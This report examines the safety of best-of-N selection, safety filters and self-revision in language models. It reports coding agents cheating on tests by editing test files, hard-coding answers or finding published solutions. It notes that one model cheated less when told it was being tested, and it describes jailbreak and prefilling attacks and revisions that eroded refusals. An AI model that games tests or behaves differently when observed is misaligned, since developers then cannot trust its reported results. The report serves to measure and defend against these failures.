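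Huang and colleagues made a similar case against plain best-of-N selection in a 2025 paper, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) describes the 2025 method as keeping the distribution of selected responses from moving too far from the responses on which the reward model is reliable. The method has a mathematical guarantee that extra samples will not make the results worse. Block co-wrote both papers. The newer one argues that the earlier method is too conservative in practice because it holds back all unusual responses equally, including unusually good ones.

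Both papers attribute the problem to reward models being unreliable on unfamiliar responses, but one limits the overall amount of selection while the other lowers the scores of individual responses that look unfamiliar. Yu and colleagues prove that their approach beats plain selection, but only for a simplified case in which the true reward is a linear function and several other conditions hold. Their evidence for using it on language models is mainly experimental.

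### Remedies and what they achieve

The simplest remedy is to choose a better N. Khalaf and colleagues' method for this, HedgeTune, uses a set of responses with both proxy scores and known true rewards to find where the true reward peaks. The operator doesn't need to run a new experiment for every N. If there are $n$ labelled samples for a prompt, the one with the $i$th lowest score would win a random draw of N with probability

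$$\binom{i-1}{N-1}\Big/\binom{n}{N}$$

Averaging the true rewards with these weights gives an estimate for any N up to $n$. The labels are hard to get, since an operator who could easily measure the true reward would not need a proxy. The best N for one kind of request may also be wrong for another.

**Soft selection** picks a sample at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s}$, where $s$ is the sample's score. At $\lambda=0$ every sample has the same chance, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches best-of-N selection. In the bleach example, the dangerous vinegar response scored 2.4 and the best correct one scored 1.9. If the other two correct responses score 1.8 and 1.7 and the refusal scores 0.5, best-of-N selection always returns the vinegar advice. Soft selection returns it 86% of the time at $\lambda=5$ and 36% at $\lambda=1$. Both rates are still higher than the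 20% from picking one of the five with equal probability, because soft selection still favors the response with the mistakenly high score.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose drawing a random number of responses (a Poisson variable plus one) and returning the one with the highest score. This method has only one setting to tune and comes within about 0.007 nats of the theoretically best trade-off between proxy reward and divergence. But that trade-off is based on the proxy reward, so the operator still has to find the point at which the true reward starts to fall.

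**Pessimism** subtracts a penalty from the score of any response that looks unfamiliar. Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary samples from the language model. The prediction is usually less accurate for responses unlike those samples, so the size of the error can serve as the penalty. Calculating it takes about as much compute as scoring the response once more.

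They tested this with Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning puzzles). The table shows the share of correct answers. Its second row uses whichever N worked best, which shows the most that tuning N could have achieved:

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score, 512 samples | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Highest score, best N | 79.3% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
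| Score minus penalty, 512 samples | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Lowest penalty only, 512 samples | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, pessimism raised accuracy with 512 samples by 9.6 percentage points, but choosing N well would have raised it by 7.8 points without a penalty. On the other two tests, choosing N well did better than combining the score with the penalty. The second row somewhat overstates the benefit of tuning N, because N was chosen using the test answers.

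The most surprising result is in the last row, where ignoring the reward model and returning the most familiar-looking response worked better than the combination on both MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, although the penalty network had been trained only on GSM8K problems. The reward model seems to have been so poor on those tests that using its scores made the selection worse. The experiment is therefore good evidence that pessimism helps with a weak reward model, but it doesn't show how much pessimism would help with a strong one.

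Pessimism penalizes unusual responses, whether or not they are harmful. If a jailbreak makes a model comply in most samples, a refusal may be the unusual response, and the penalty could favour compliance.

**Voting among the top-scored samples** combines two of the rules in this report. The system scores all N samples, keeps the best few and takes a majority vote among them. Keeping one sample is the same as best-of-N selection, and keeping all of them is the same as ordinary voting. We can compare the three using the reward model that 10% of harmful responses fool. The table gives the calculated chance of a harmful result from 25 samples, where $p$ is the chance that a single sample is harmful:

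| Rule | $p=0.3$ | $p=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 53% | 84% |
| Majority of all 25 | 1.7% | 98% |
| Majority of the top 5 | 3.8% | 26% |

A hybrid method filters the samples with a reward model and then takes a vote among the rest. The filter removes most of the harmful samples that the reward model doesn't overrate, and a few overrated responses can't win the vote on their own. The hybrid is slightly worse than ordinary voting when most samples are safe and far better when most are harmful.

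The size of the shortlist has to grow with N. With 1,000 samples at $p=0.3$, the reward model overrates about 30 harmful responses, more than enough to fill all five places. If the system instead keeps the top fifth, or 200 samples, those 30 lose the vote to about 170 refusals. The calculation also assumes that overrated responses are a small minority. If a flaw in the reward model favours a large share of the harmful samples, they will win the vote as well.

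### Agents chosen by test results

Developers often run a coding agent several times on the same task and keep a version that passes the tests. The proxy reward is for passing the tests, while the true reward is for a working program. An agent can pass the tests without solving the task, for example by editing the test files or hard-coding the expected answers.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and checked every run for cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. On average, models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so someone who picked a passing run at random would have had a 37.1% chance of getting one that involved cheating. The strictest instructions not to cheat reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating.

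Selection is most dangerous on tasks that an agent can rarely do honestly. Suppose each run has a 5% chance of passing by cheating. If it also has a 60% chance of passing honestly, about 8% of passing runs are cheats. If the chance of an honest pass is only 1%, the share is 83%. Sixteen runs then have a 63% chance of producing at least one pass, and the developer may believe that repeated attempts have solved a hard problem.

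The security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for current models in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate is 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7 from the same tests. If the runs are independent and equally likely to involve cheating, the formula for repeated attempts gives the chance of at least one cheat in 16 runs:

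| Model | Cheating rate per run | At least one cheat in 16 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 12% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 49% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | nearly 100% |

The rates are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also has a rate of 4.1%, and Faisal gives its confidence interval as 1.2% to 7.8%. Over 16 runs, that range gives an 18% to 73% chance of at least one cheat.

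The calculation also overstates the risk if an agent cheats much more on some tasks than on others, because once it has cheated in one run of a task, cheating in more runs of that task doesn't affect whether there was at least one cheat. Suppose an agent cheats 51% of the time in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the rest. Its average rate is still 4.1%, but the average chance of at least one cheat in 16 runs is only 8%, compared with 49% if all the scenarios were alike. But a developer whose task resembles one of the two bad scenarios is almost certain to get at least one cheat in 16 runs.

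Some evidence suggests that real rates are this uneven. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that, on a different benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs overall, but hardly ever outside two environments. In one environment designed to tempt models into cheating, its rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt included a line identifying it as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The author calls these results very tentative. If the effect is real, published rates could understate cheating in ordinary work, where nothing suggests a test.

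A cheat among the 16 runs does harm only if the system selects it. If every run passes and the system picks one at random, the chance of returning a cheat is the same as for a single run, or 4.1% for Fable 5.2. If cheating scores higher than honest work, perhaps because only a cheat passes every test, the chance rises to the full 49% under the same assumptions.

When agents can see each other's work, their runs are no longer independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents, in which 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. Most also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. Copying needn't make the first cheat more likely, but it can turn one cheat into many and leave the selector with few honest runs to choose from. Runs that compete for selection should therefore not share a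 record of earlier attempts.

Developers can also check responses for cheating before selecting one. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several ways to detect cheating in programming tasks. A language model judge was highly effective in clear cases, while extra tests hidden from the agent added very little. Such judges still miss some cases, so the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats the cheating rates from its own automated monitor as lower bounds.

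Making cheating harder may work better than catching it afterwards. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the test environment reduced cheating by about 88% without making agents worse at honest work. For an agent that cheats in 4.1% of runs, the same reduction would lower the chance of at least one cheat in 16 independent runs from 49% to about 8%.

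## Does adding a safety filter make best-of-N selection safe?

Many systems draw N samples, discard those that a safety filter classifies as unsafe, and return the highest-scored sample that remains. If none remains, they refuse. The reward model scores only quality, so if the filter misses an unsafe response, the system will return it whenever it scores highest among the remaining samples.

In the bleach example, the dangerous advice to add vinegar would probably pass the filter. It reads like ordinary household advice, and safety filters check for harmful intent and forbidden subjects, not factual mistakes. It also had the highest score, so the user would still get it.

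### How much gets past a filter

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems for detecting misuse, including dedicated filters and general language models used as filters. The five best at checking responses caught 94–96% of the harmful ones. Most of the five wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of harmless responses, though one flagged 6.9%. The test left out borderline cases, so these figures are probably close to the best an operator can expect.

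Filters do worse on harder or broader tests. In *TRACE* (2026), the most balanced of 18 filters missed 10.6% of unsafe final responses and wrongly flagged 14.8% of safe ones. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), two widely used filters, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of the items it missed were outside what it was designed to catch.

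### How selection favours the filter's mistakes

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, use the term safety hacking for selecting a response that passes the safety filter but is in fact unsafe. It takes two errors. The filter has to let an unsafe response through, and the reward model has to score that response above every safe one that passed. (If no safe response passed, the filter's error is enough.)

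Let $S(t)$ be the chance that a random sample is safe, passes the filter and scores above $t$. Let $U(t)$ be the chance that it is unsafe, passes the filter and scores above $t$. For any threshold $t$,

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe response selected})\;\ge\;(1-S(t))^N-(1-S(t)-U(t))^N$$

The first term is the chance that none of the safe responses that passed the filter scores above $t$. The second is the chance that no response that passed, safe or unsafe, scores above $t$. The difference is the chance that at least one unsafe response scores above $t$ and no safe one does, in which case the system selects an unsafe response.

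Suppose 20% of a model's responses to some prompt are unsafe and the filter catches 95% of them, so 1% of all samples are unsafe but pass. If all of these score higher than any safe response can, we can set $t$ to the highest possible safe score. Then $S(t)=0$, $U(t)=0.01$, and the bound becomes $1-0.99^N$. This is the formula for repeated attempts, as with the inverted ranking earlier. The system returns an unsafe response 63% of the time with 100 samples and 99% of the time with 500. If the scores were unrelated to safety, the rate would stay at about 1.2% regardless of the number of samples.

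Unsafe responses don't have to outscore every safe one for this to happen. Wachi and colleagues prove that the chance of safety hacking approaches 100% if there are thresholds $t_N$ for which

$$N\,S(t_N)\to 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad N\,U(t_N)\to\infty$$

As N grows, we can raise the threshold so that the expected number of safe responses above it approaches zero while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without limit. This happens when unsafe responses have the heavier upper tail, meaning that their share of responses keeps growing as the score rises.

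In a simulation from the same paper, a reward model meets this condition even though, among responses that pass the filter, it scores a safe one above an unsafe one 72% of the time. In the simulation, 39% of samples are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. The safe responses that pass have an average score of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, while the unsafe ones that pass have an average of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1.0.

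Even so, safety hacking rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192, because high-scoring responses are much more likely to be unsafe than safe. At a threshold of 1.5, $S(t)$ is about 0.009% and $U(t)$ about 0.097%, a ratio of about ten to one, and the bound for 1,000 samples is 57%. When both groups had a standard deviation of 0.2, safety hacking fell to zero by 32 samples. More samples are dangerous only if the reward model sometimes greatly overrates unsafe responses that pass the filter.

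A better filter delays safety hacking but doesn't necessarily prevent it. Wachi and colleagues construct a case in which a share $\epsilon$ of samples are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore all the others. As $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero, so do the average errors of both the filter and the reward model. But about $3/\epsilon$ samples are always enough for a 95% chance of selecting an unsafe response, so halving the filter's errors only doubles the number of samples needed.

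Much of the danger comes from filtering before selection. Suppose the system in the 1% example instead selected the highest-scored of all 100 samples and then ran the filter on that response alone, refusing if it failed. The selected response would almost certainly be unsafe, but the filter would miss it only 5% of the time, so the chance of harm would be about 5%, compared with 63% when the system filters first. This assumes that the filter catches high-scoring unsafe responses at least as often as other unsafe responses. The drawback is that the system would sometimes refuse even when it had good alternatives.

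### An experiment with real models

Wachi and colleagues also tested the effect on language models. They took 714 prompts from three public collections used to test models' resistance to misuse, and drew 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. The filter, Llama Guard 3, passed responses with an estimated probability of being safe of at least 95%, and a reward model called Beaver ranked those that passed. They used a separate classifier, from the HarmBench project, to determine which responses were really unsafe. To get results for smaller N, they put each prompt's responses in 100 random orders and used the first N in each order.

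With the Beaver reward model, safety hacking rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. It fell to 6.8% when Beaver was replaced with another reward model, Skywork. The responses, the filter's decisions and the safety labels were the same, so the difference came entirely from how the two models ranked the responses.

The researchers split the total into cases where no safe response was available among those that passed, and cases where an unsafe response outscored the best safe one. They also repeated the Beaver experiment with ShieldGemma as the filter, adjusted to pass about as many responses as Llama Guard:

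| Filter | Reward model | N | No safe candidate | Unsafe outscored safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | either | 1 | 9.1% | 0% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Beaver | 256 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 13.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Skywork | 256 | 1.6% | 5.3% | 6.8% |
| ShieldGemma | Beaver | 1 | 12.1% | 0% | 12.1% |
| ShieldGemma | Beaver | 256 | 1.0% | 13.8% | 14.8% |

(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.) With one sample, an unsafe response has no other candidate to outscore, so every case is of the first kind. Drawing more samples nearly always produces a safe candidate, which is the benefit of best-of-N selection here. With Beaver, however, unsafe candidates outscored safe ones often enough to more than cancel this benefit. In the ShieldGemma test at N = 256, when both safe and unsafe candidates were present, an unsafe one was selected 35% of the time.

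Beaver's purpose probably explains much of this. *Safe RLHF* (2023), the project that produced it, trains separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) describes the version used here as a helpfulness model. The most helpful response to a harmful request is often the most harmful one. Wachi and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, their result with Beaver is good evidence of a risk in systems that leave safety entirely to the filter, but weak evidence about reward models that also penalize harm.

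The HarmBench classifier makes mistakes too, and selection could favour responses that it wrongly labels unsafe. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-5 mini score the selected responses, giving the lowest score to those that were unsafe or useless. With Beaver, these scores also got worse as N grew. The ShieldGemma result is weaker evidence because the rise of 2.7 percentage points is not much larger than the standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points.

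All these percentages exclude requests for which no response passed the filter. ShieldGemma rejected the single response to 14.2% of requests at N = 1, but all 256 responses to only 1.3%. If we count these cases as refusals, the share of all requests that got an unsafe response rose from about 10.4% at N = 1 to 14.6% at N = 256, a larger increase than the table shows.

The same correction makes Skywork's improvement look smaller. Llama Guard passed about 83% of responses to a separate set of validation prompts. If it passed a similar share of the test responses, about 7.6% of all requests got an unsafe response at N = 1, compared with at most 6.8% at N = 256. So even with Skywork, the better reward model, using 256 samples made the system only slightly safer on these prompts.

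### Limiting the influence of the score

Wachi and colleagues also tested a regularized method, which picks at random among the responses that pass the filter but favors those with higher scores. No response can be more than $1+R/\beta$ times as likely to be picked as it would be in an even draw, where $R$ is the range of allowed scores and $\beta$ sets the strength of the regularization.

This limits safety hacking at every N. In the simulation, 2.5% of the responses that passed were unsafe, and the cap was five with $\beta=1$, so the rate could not exceed 12.5%. The measured rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4%, while the rate under plain selection approached 100%. With weaker regularization ($\beta=0.02$), safety hacking reached 15.2% at 8,192 samples.

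With Skywork, however, the regularized method did worse than plain selection, with 8.7% safety hacking at N = 256 compared with 6.8%. Among responses that passed the filter, the one Skywork scored highest was more likely to be safe than a typical one. Plain selection always chose that response, whereas the regularized method sometimes chose lower-scored ones, which were more often unsafe. The regularized method keeps the result close to the filter's own error rate, which helps if the reward model favours unsafe responses and hurts if it favours safe ones. Like the soft selection discussed earlier, it can't identify the unsafe responses that the filter wrongly passed.

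### Ranking by safety instead

The risk is different if the system ranks responses by safety in the first place. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports early experiments at Anthropic with a system that drew 16 responses and used a preference model to find the least harmful. Paid testers tried to make this system and three alternatives misbehave. This system was the hardest to attack at all three model sizes, even though the testers saw the two best-ranked responses at each turn and could continue with the more harmful one. The researchers also noticed that it tended to avoid harm by being evasive, which is a natural result of selecting for low harm.

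*SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested selection by safety score against prefilling, a strong attack in which the attacker forces the response to begin with compliant words, such as the first step of a set of instructions, and the model continues from there. On one set of harmful prompts, the attack succeeded 89.7% of the time against an undefended Llama 3 8B. Choosing the response that a small version of Llama Guard scored safest out of 32 lowered this to 58.2%.

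That is a large improvement, but independent samples and a perfect scorer would do much better. If each sample independently had an 89.7% chance of being harmful, all 32 would be harmful only 3% of the time. The gap suggests that the attack made nearly every sample harmful for some prompts, that the scorer made mistakes, or both.

More elaborate searches did worse for the same computation. Beam search, which extends several partial responses and keeps the best-scored ones, left attack success at 75.8%. A tree search like those used in game-playing programs left it at 79.4%. Both use much of their computation to score unfinished responses. In one test, doubling the number of continuations that beam search explored lowered attack success from 78% to 56%, but increased the computation from 122 to 320 TFLOP (trillion arithmetic operations).

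Qiu and colleagues' own method, Saffron-1, uses a scorer that rates every possible next token at once, so the scorer runs only once per partial response. Saffron-1 lowered attack success to 40.9% with the same amount of computation as best-of-32 selection. It needed about 60 TFLOP to reach about 40%, compared with about 190 for the strongest alternative, though the TFLOP figures come from only a tenth of the prompts.

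Even for Saffron-1, each further improvement gets more expensive. The table shows attack success for different search widths, the number of partial responses the search keeps:

| Width | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 82.7% | 74.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% | 49.7% | 38.2% | 33.6% |

Each doubling of the width lowers the attack success rate by 5 to 12 percentage points, and a third of the attacks still succeed at the largest width. The responses were at most 32 tokens long, so the test couldn't show whether a longer response would have turned harmful later. Because all the prompts were harmful, the results also don't show how often the method would refuse harmless requests.

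An operator can also rank by both qualities at once. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, subtract a harm penalty from the helpfulness score:

$$r_\lambda = r-\lambda c$$

Here $r$ is the helpfulness score, $c$ is the harm score from a second model, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's size. The researchers use a small set of prompts to find the smallest $\lambda$ that keeps average predicted harm within a chosen limit. For Llama 3.2 3B, this $\lambda$ was 0.6. According to the learned harm model used for evaluation, best-of-N selection produced highly harmful responses without the penalty, and adding the penalty greatly reduced the harm.

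When GPT-4o-mini judged the same outputs, though, the penalty made little difference. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini mixes up helpfulness and harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. That is plausible, but the evidence for greater safety then depends on a learned harm model. The penalty also misses any harmful response that the harm model rates as harmless, just as a filter would. Because the budget applies to average harm, a few very harmful responses can remain.

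### A test in which the true outcome is known

Experiments on language models have to rely on a judge to decide which responses are unsafe. Experiments with a simulated robot avoid this problem because the simulator records whether the robot broke a safety rule. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, studied a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A verifier predicted the result of each sequence, scored it for safety and progress, and chose the one with the best score. The researchers added errors to the verifier, such as randomly shifting the predicted positions of objects by about 10 centimetres.

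One analysis studied a system that, like a filtered language model, discarded every sequence its verifier predicted to be unsafe, then chose the one with the most predicted progress. When the predicted positions contained errors, the system chose an unsafe sequence in 95 decisions at N = 5 and in 161 at N = 75. The verifier had predicted that all of these sequences were safe, so no rule relying only on its predictions could have caught them.

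Part of this increase may instead come from a difference in which decisions were counted. At N = 5, the filter rejected every sequence at 268 decisions, and the researchers left those decisions out of the count. At N = 75, the filter always passed at least one sequence, so the count included those decisions, which may have been unusually dangerous.

Overall results also got worse in some tasks. In one group involving simulated human hands, safety violations rose from 10% of runs at N = 30 to 18% at N = 75, and the share of runs completed safely fell from 82% to 70%. The researchers picked out this group after seeing the results, but the pattern held when they increased the number of runs per task from 10 to 18.

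Across all 60 tasks, however, selection with a faulty verifier was still slightly better than no selection. Violations fell from 10.3% with a single sample to 9.1% with 75 samples. A perfect verifier lowered them to 4.5%, so the faulty verifier's errors eliminated about four fifths of the possible improvement.

### What an operator should measure

A filter's average accuracy is not enough to predict which of these outcomes will occur. Suppose 30% of a model's responses to a prompt are unsafe, and compare two filters. The first misses 5% of unsafe responses, but the reward model scores those below every safe response. The second misses 1%, but the reward model scores those above every safe response. With 100 samples, the system almost never returns an unsafe response with the first filter, but does so 26% of the time with the second, more accurate one.

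The operator should run the whole system at the N it will use and measure the share of selected responses that are unsafe. People, or a judge independent of both the filter and the reward model, need to check only one response per request. If none of 300 selected responses is unsafe, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate for similar requests is below about 1%. The test should include jailbreaks as well as ordinary requests, because an average over ordinary use could hide a high rate on the prompts that attackers choose. Even a low rate on jailbreaks matters, because an attacker can repeat requests.

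It helps to record how often the system refuses because no response passed the filter. Otherwise, a change in refusals can look like a change in safety, as in the Skywork comparison. On harmless requests, this count also shows how much over-refusal the filter causes.

If the share of unsafe responses is too high, the operator can find the cause by labelling the other responses that passed the filter for a sample of requests. If no safe response passed, the operator needs a better filter or a model that refuses more reliably. If a safe response passed but wasn't selected, a different reward model or a smaller N may help. Comparing the selected response with a random one that passed the filter shows whether the ranking makes the system safer or more dangerous.

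An operator who raises N has to measure the risk again, because it can fall at first and then rise as N grows, as it did with the reward model that incorrectly scores a tenth of harmful responses.

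## Does self-revision strengthen or weaken refusals?

Unlike voting and best-of-N selection, which choose among responses a model has already written, self-revision produces a new response, so it can replace a refusal with a harmful one. Two studies found that revision made responses much safer, but a third found that it made small open models comply with more harmful requests.

### Revising harmful drafts

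In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used self-revision to produce training data. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which usually gave harmful responses to prompts designed to provoke them. For instance, when a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers told the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its response and rewrite the response without it. The revised response advised against the hacking because it would invade the neighbour's privacy.

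In one study, a model revised each of its responses four times, each time using one of 16 written principles picked at random. After every revision, a preference model trained on human comparisons rated the responses more harmless but less helpful. The researchers also read the responses and found that the first revision removed most of the harm and that later improvements were less obvious. They warn that the preference model is less reliable at high scores, so the later gains may be smaller than they look.

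Large models did almost as well when told to rewrite the response without a critique, and many critiques were inaccurate or exaggerated. Most of the benefit of self-revision therefore seems to come from the instruction to remove harmful content.

In *Break the Breakout*, Kim, Yuk and Cho (2024) used revision to defend against jailbreaks. They tested three open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 619 jailbreak prompts. A separate harm model, from the same project as the Beaver reward model, scored each response. If the score indicated harm, they had the language model complete the sentence "The problem with this response is that" and then write a new version that began with a refusal. They repeated this until the score no longer indicated harm.

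| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | One revision | Up to ten revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 11.9% | 10.4% | 0% | not needed |
| Starling | 74.1% | 47.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Zephyr | 79.7% | 48.7% | 5.3% | 1.4% |

The first revision fixed about 93% of Zephyr's harmful responses, but the second fixed only about 45% of the rest. In a typical failure, the model described the harm correctly and then obeyed the jailbreak again, because the revision prompt included the jailbreak's text. Putting the request and response into JSON, a format for structured data, made the model more likely to treat them as text to edit. With this format, Zephyr's attack success rate fell to 1.8% after one revision and 0.1% after ten.

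These figures probably overstate the safety of the final responses. The same harm model selected the responses to revise and scored the results, so any harmful response it missed went unrevised and counted as safe. Because the process never revised a response once the model had classified it as safe, the measured attack success rate could only stay the same or fall. Even replacing each flagged response with a fresh sample would have lowered it. But for Starling, one round of resampling could not have brought the rate below about 55%, so the fall to 2% is good evidence that rewriting helped.

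### Revising refusals

Yang and colleagues found the opposite with a more ordinary revision prompt. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 37 harmful prompts, most of them from earlier safety testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, and on 50 English and 50 Korean prompts from MultiJail. The system prompt described the model only as a helpful assistant. In each round, the researchers asked the model to give feedback on its previous response and then update it, for up to 16 drafts in all. The model revised every draft, harmful or not.

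Revision raised the attack success rate for most combinations of model size and prompt set, including all three prompt sets with the 3-billion-parameter model. The paper reports these rates only in charts.

The 3-billion-parameter model produced the imbalance mentioned earlier, changing from refusal to compliance almost twice as often as the reverse. If each draft were just a fresh sample, the two kinds of change would be about equally common, so the imbalance suggests a real drift towards compliance. But the ratio doesn't show how large the drift was. Changes for a single prompt must alternate in direction, so the difference between the two totals is the net number of prompts that moved to compliance. If there were 16 changes to compliance and 8 to refusal, that would be eight of the 37 prompts, or 22 percentage points. If there were 4 and 2, it would be two prompts, or 5 points.

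In one example, the researchers asked for a Twitter bio for a white nationalist, and the model refused. In its next draft, it wrote that the user was "seeking a specific response" and produced a bio about traditional values and heritage. Yang and colleagues think this happens because the model has no safety guidance. It first justifies its refusal, then refines the response until it answers the request. This is plausible because asking the model to improve a refusal suggests that something is missing, most obviously an answer.

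A similar drift can happen when the pressure comes from a user. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that nearly all responses were safe at the start of a conversation, but about 45% were safe by a depth of 11. Safety didn't recover even when more of the user's later messages were harmless. The model's earlier concessions may have made further compliance more likely, though the paper doesn't claim this was the only cause.

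### Is the missing safety instruction to blame?

Another experiment in the same study suggests that a safety instruction doesn't stop self-revision from weakening refusals. Yang and colleagues gave one copy of the 7-billion-parameter model a system prompt telling it to act ethically and refuse when necessary, and told another to serve the user like a butler. The copy told to act ethically started with a lower attack success rate, but revision raised the rate for both.

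The three studies also differ in other ways:

| Study | First drafts | Drafts revised | What the revision prompt asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Mostly harmful | All | Removal of harmful content |
| Kim and colleagues | 12–80% harmful | Only those flagged as harmful | A refusal with reasons and a safe alternative |
| Yang and colleagues | Both refusals and harmful responses | All | Feedback and an update |

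As the two-state chain showed, the effect of revision depends on how many first drafts are harmful. Suppose one round turns 90% of harmful drafts into refusals and 10% of refusals into harmful responses. After that round, 10% of responses are harmful, whatever the share was before. The same process can therefore look like a strong defence in a study where 75% of first drafts were harmful and a serious danger in one where only 2% were.

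If the system revises only harmful drafts, the share of harmful responses falls from 75% to 7.5% in the first case and from 2% to 0.2% in the second. These reductions require a perfect harm detector, but a detector that misclassifies 5% of harmful drafts and 5% of refusals would still lower the 2% to about 0.8%.

The first two studies therefore don't contradict the third. Bai and colleagues had few refusals to revise, so they had little chance to see revision undo them. Kim and colleagues revised a refusal only if the harm model flagged it by mistake.

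The wording of the revision prompt probably also matters. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, about half of the changes to compliance had no matching change back to refusal. If their prompt had corrected harmful drafts as reliably as Kim and colleagues' first revision did, the next draft would have reversed nearly every change to compliance. A prompt that identifies a response as harmful and asks for a refusal seems to work much better than one that only asks for an update.

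Model size doesn't explain the conflict, because both studies included models with about 7 billion parameters. The type of attack doesn't explain it either, because Kim and colleagues used jailbreaks, which interfered with revision and should have made their results worse.

A fair test would use the same model and prompts throughout, and vary only the revision instruction and whether the system revises refusals. Until someone does this, it is hard to tell how much each factor contributes. An operator can avoid much of the risk by revising refusals only when there is a specific reason to, but this also preserves needless refusals, such as the one in the bleach example.

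### Debate between copies and between different models

In Yang and colleagues' debates, the models revised their responses after reading each other's, and one of them, acting as judge, chose the final response. When all the debaters were copies of one model, attack success usually rose less than it did with self-revision.

However, the two methods differed in other ways that could affect the result. The researchers limited both to 16 responses per request, so eight copies could revise only once each, while a model alone could revise 15 times. The judge might also have rejected some harmful responses, whereas self-revision always returns the last draft.

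Attacks succeeded more often against debating copies of a model than against a single response at every model size except the largest, 14 billion parameters. At that size, all or all but one of the copies usually refused from the start. Even so, in one case a single harmful response was enough for the attack to succeed. With the 3-billion-parameter model, two attacks succeeded even though every copy had refused at first. In one debate about how to hotwire a car, both copies refused, but one then called the previous response "accurate" and gave simplified instructions as an update.

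Debates between different models usually ended with responses about as safe as those of the safest model in the debate. In tests with Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, Qwen and Llama together became safer than either model alone. When asked what tools are needed to cut down a stop sign, Llama listed some and Qwen refused. After reading Qwen's response, Llama refused too. The safest model overall was not the safest on every prompt, so the others could sometimes correct it.

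Giving versions of the same model different instructions may provide some of the same benefit. When the ethical and butler-like versions of Qwen debated each other, attack success stayed low, although revision had made each version less safe on its own. This suggests a model is less likely to abandon a refusal if it can see another response that gives reasons for refusing. But these experiments used small models and few prompts, so they don't show that a safer model will always prevail.

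### Feedback that identifies the violation

More precise feedback can also make revision safer. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FORMALJUDGE* with AI agents that use tools such as email and file sharing. Their system breaks a safety requirement into simple questions, such as whether the agent clicked a link and whether the link was suspicious. A language model answers these questions from the record of the agent's actions, and a formal logic program uses the answers to determine whether the agent broke a rule. If it did, the agent gets the rule, the violation and a short explanation, then tries the task again.

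With this feedback, Claude Opus 4.5's share of safe responses rose from 70.7% to 99.8% over three rounds. Smaller models also improved but ended with lower shares, with Qwen 14B rising from 34.3% to 74.2% and Qwen 7B from 30.8% to 49.4%.

The paper is inconsistent about whether vaguer feedback helps. According to its introduction, feedback from ordinary language model judges brought no improvement or made agents less safe. In the detailed results, basic revision without structured feedback did make Claude less safe, but judges that used worked examples or step-by-step reasoning raised its safety to 83.5% and 85.5%. So vaguer feedback could help, though much less than formal feedback.

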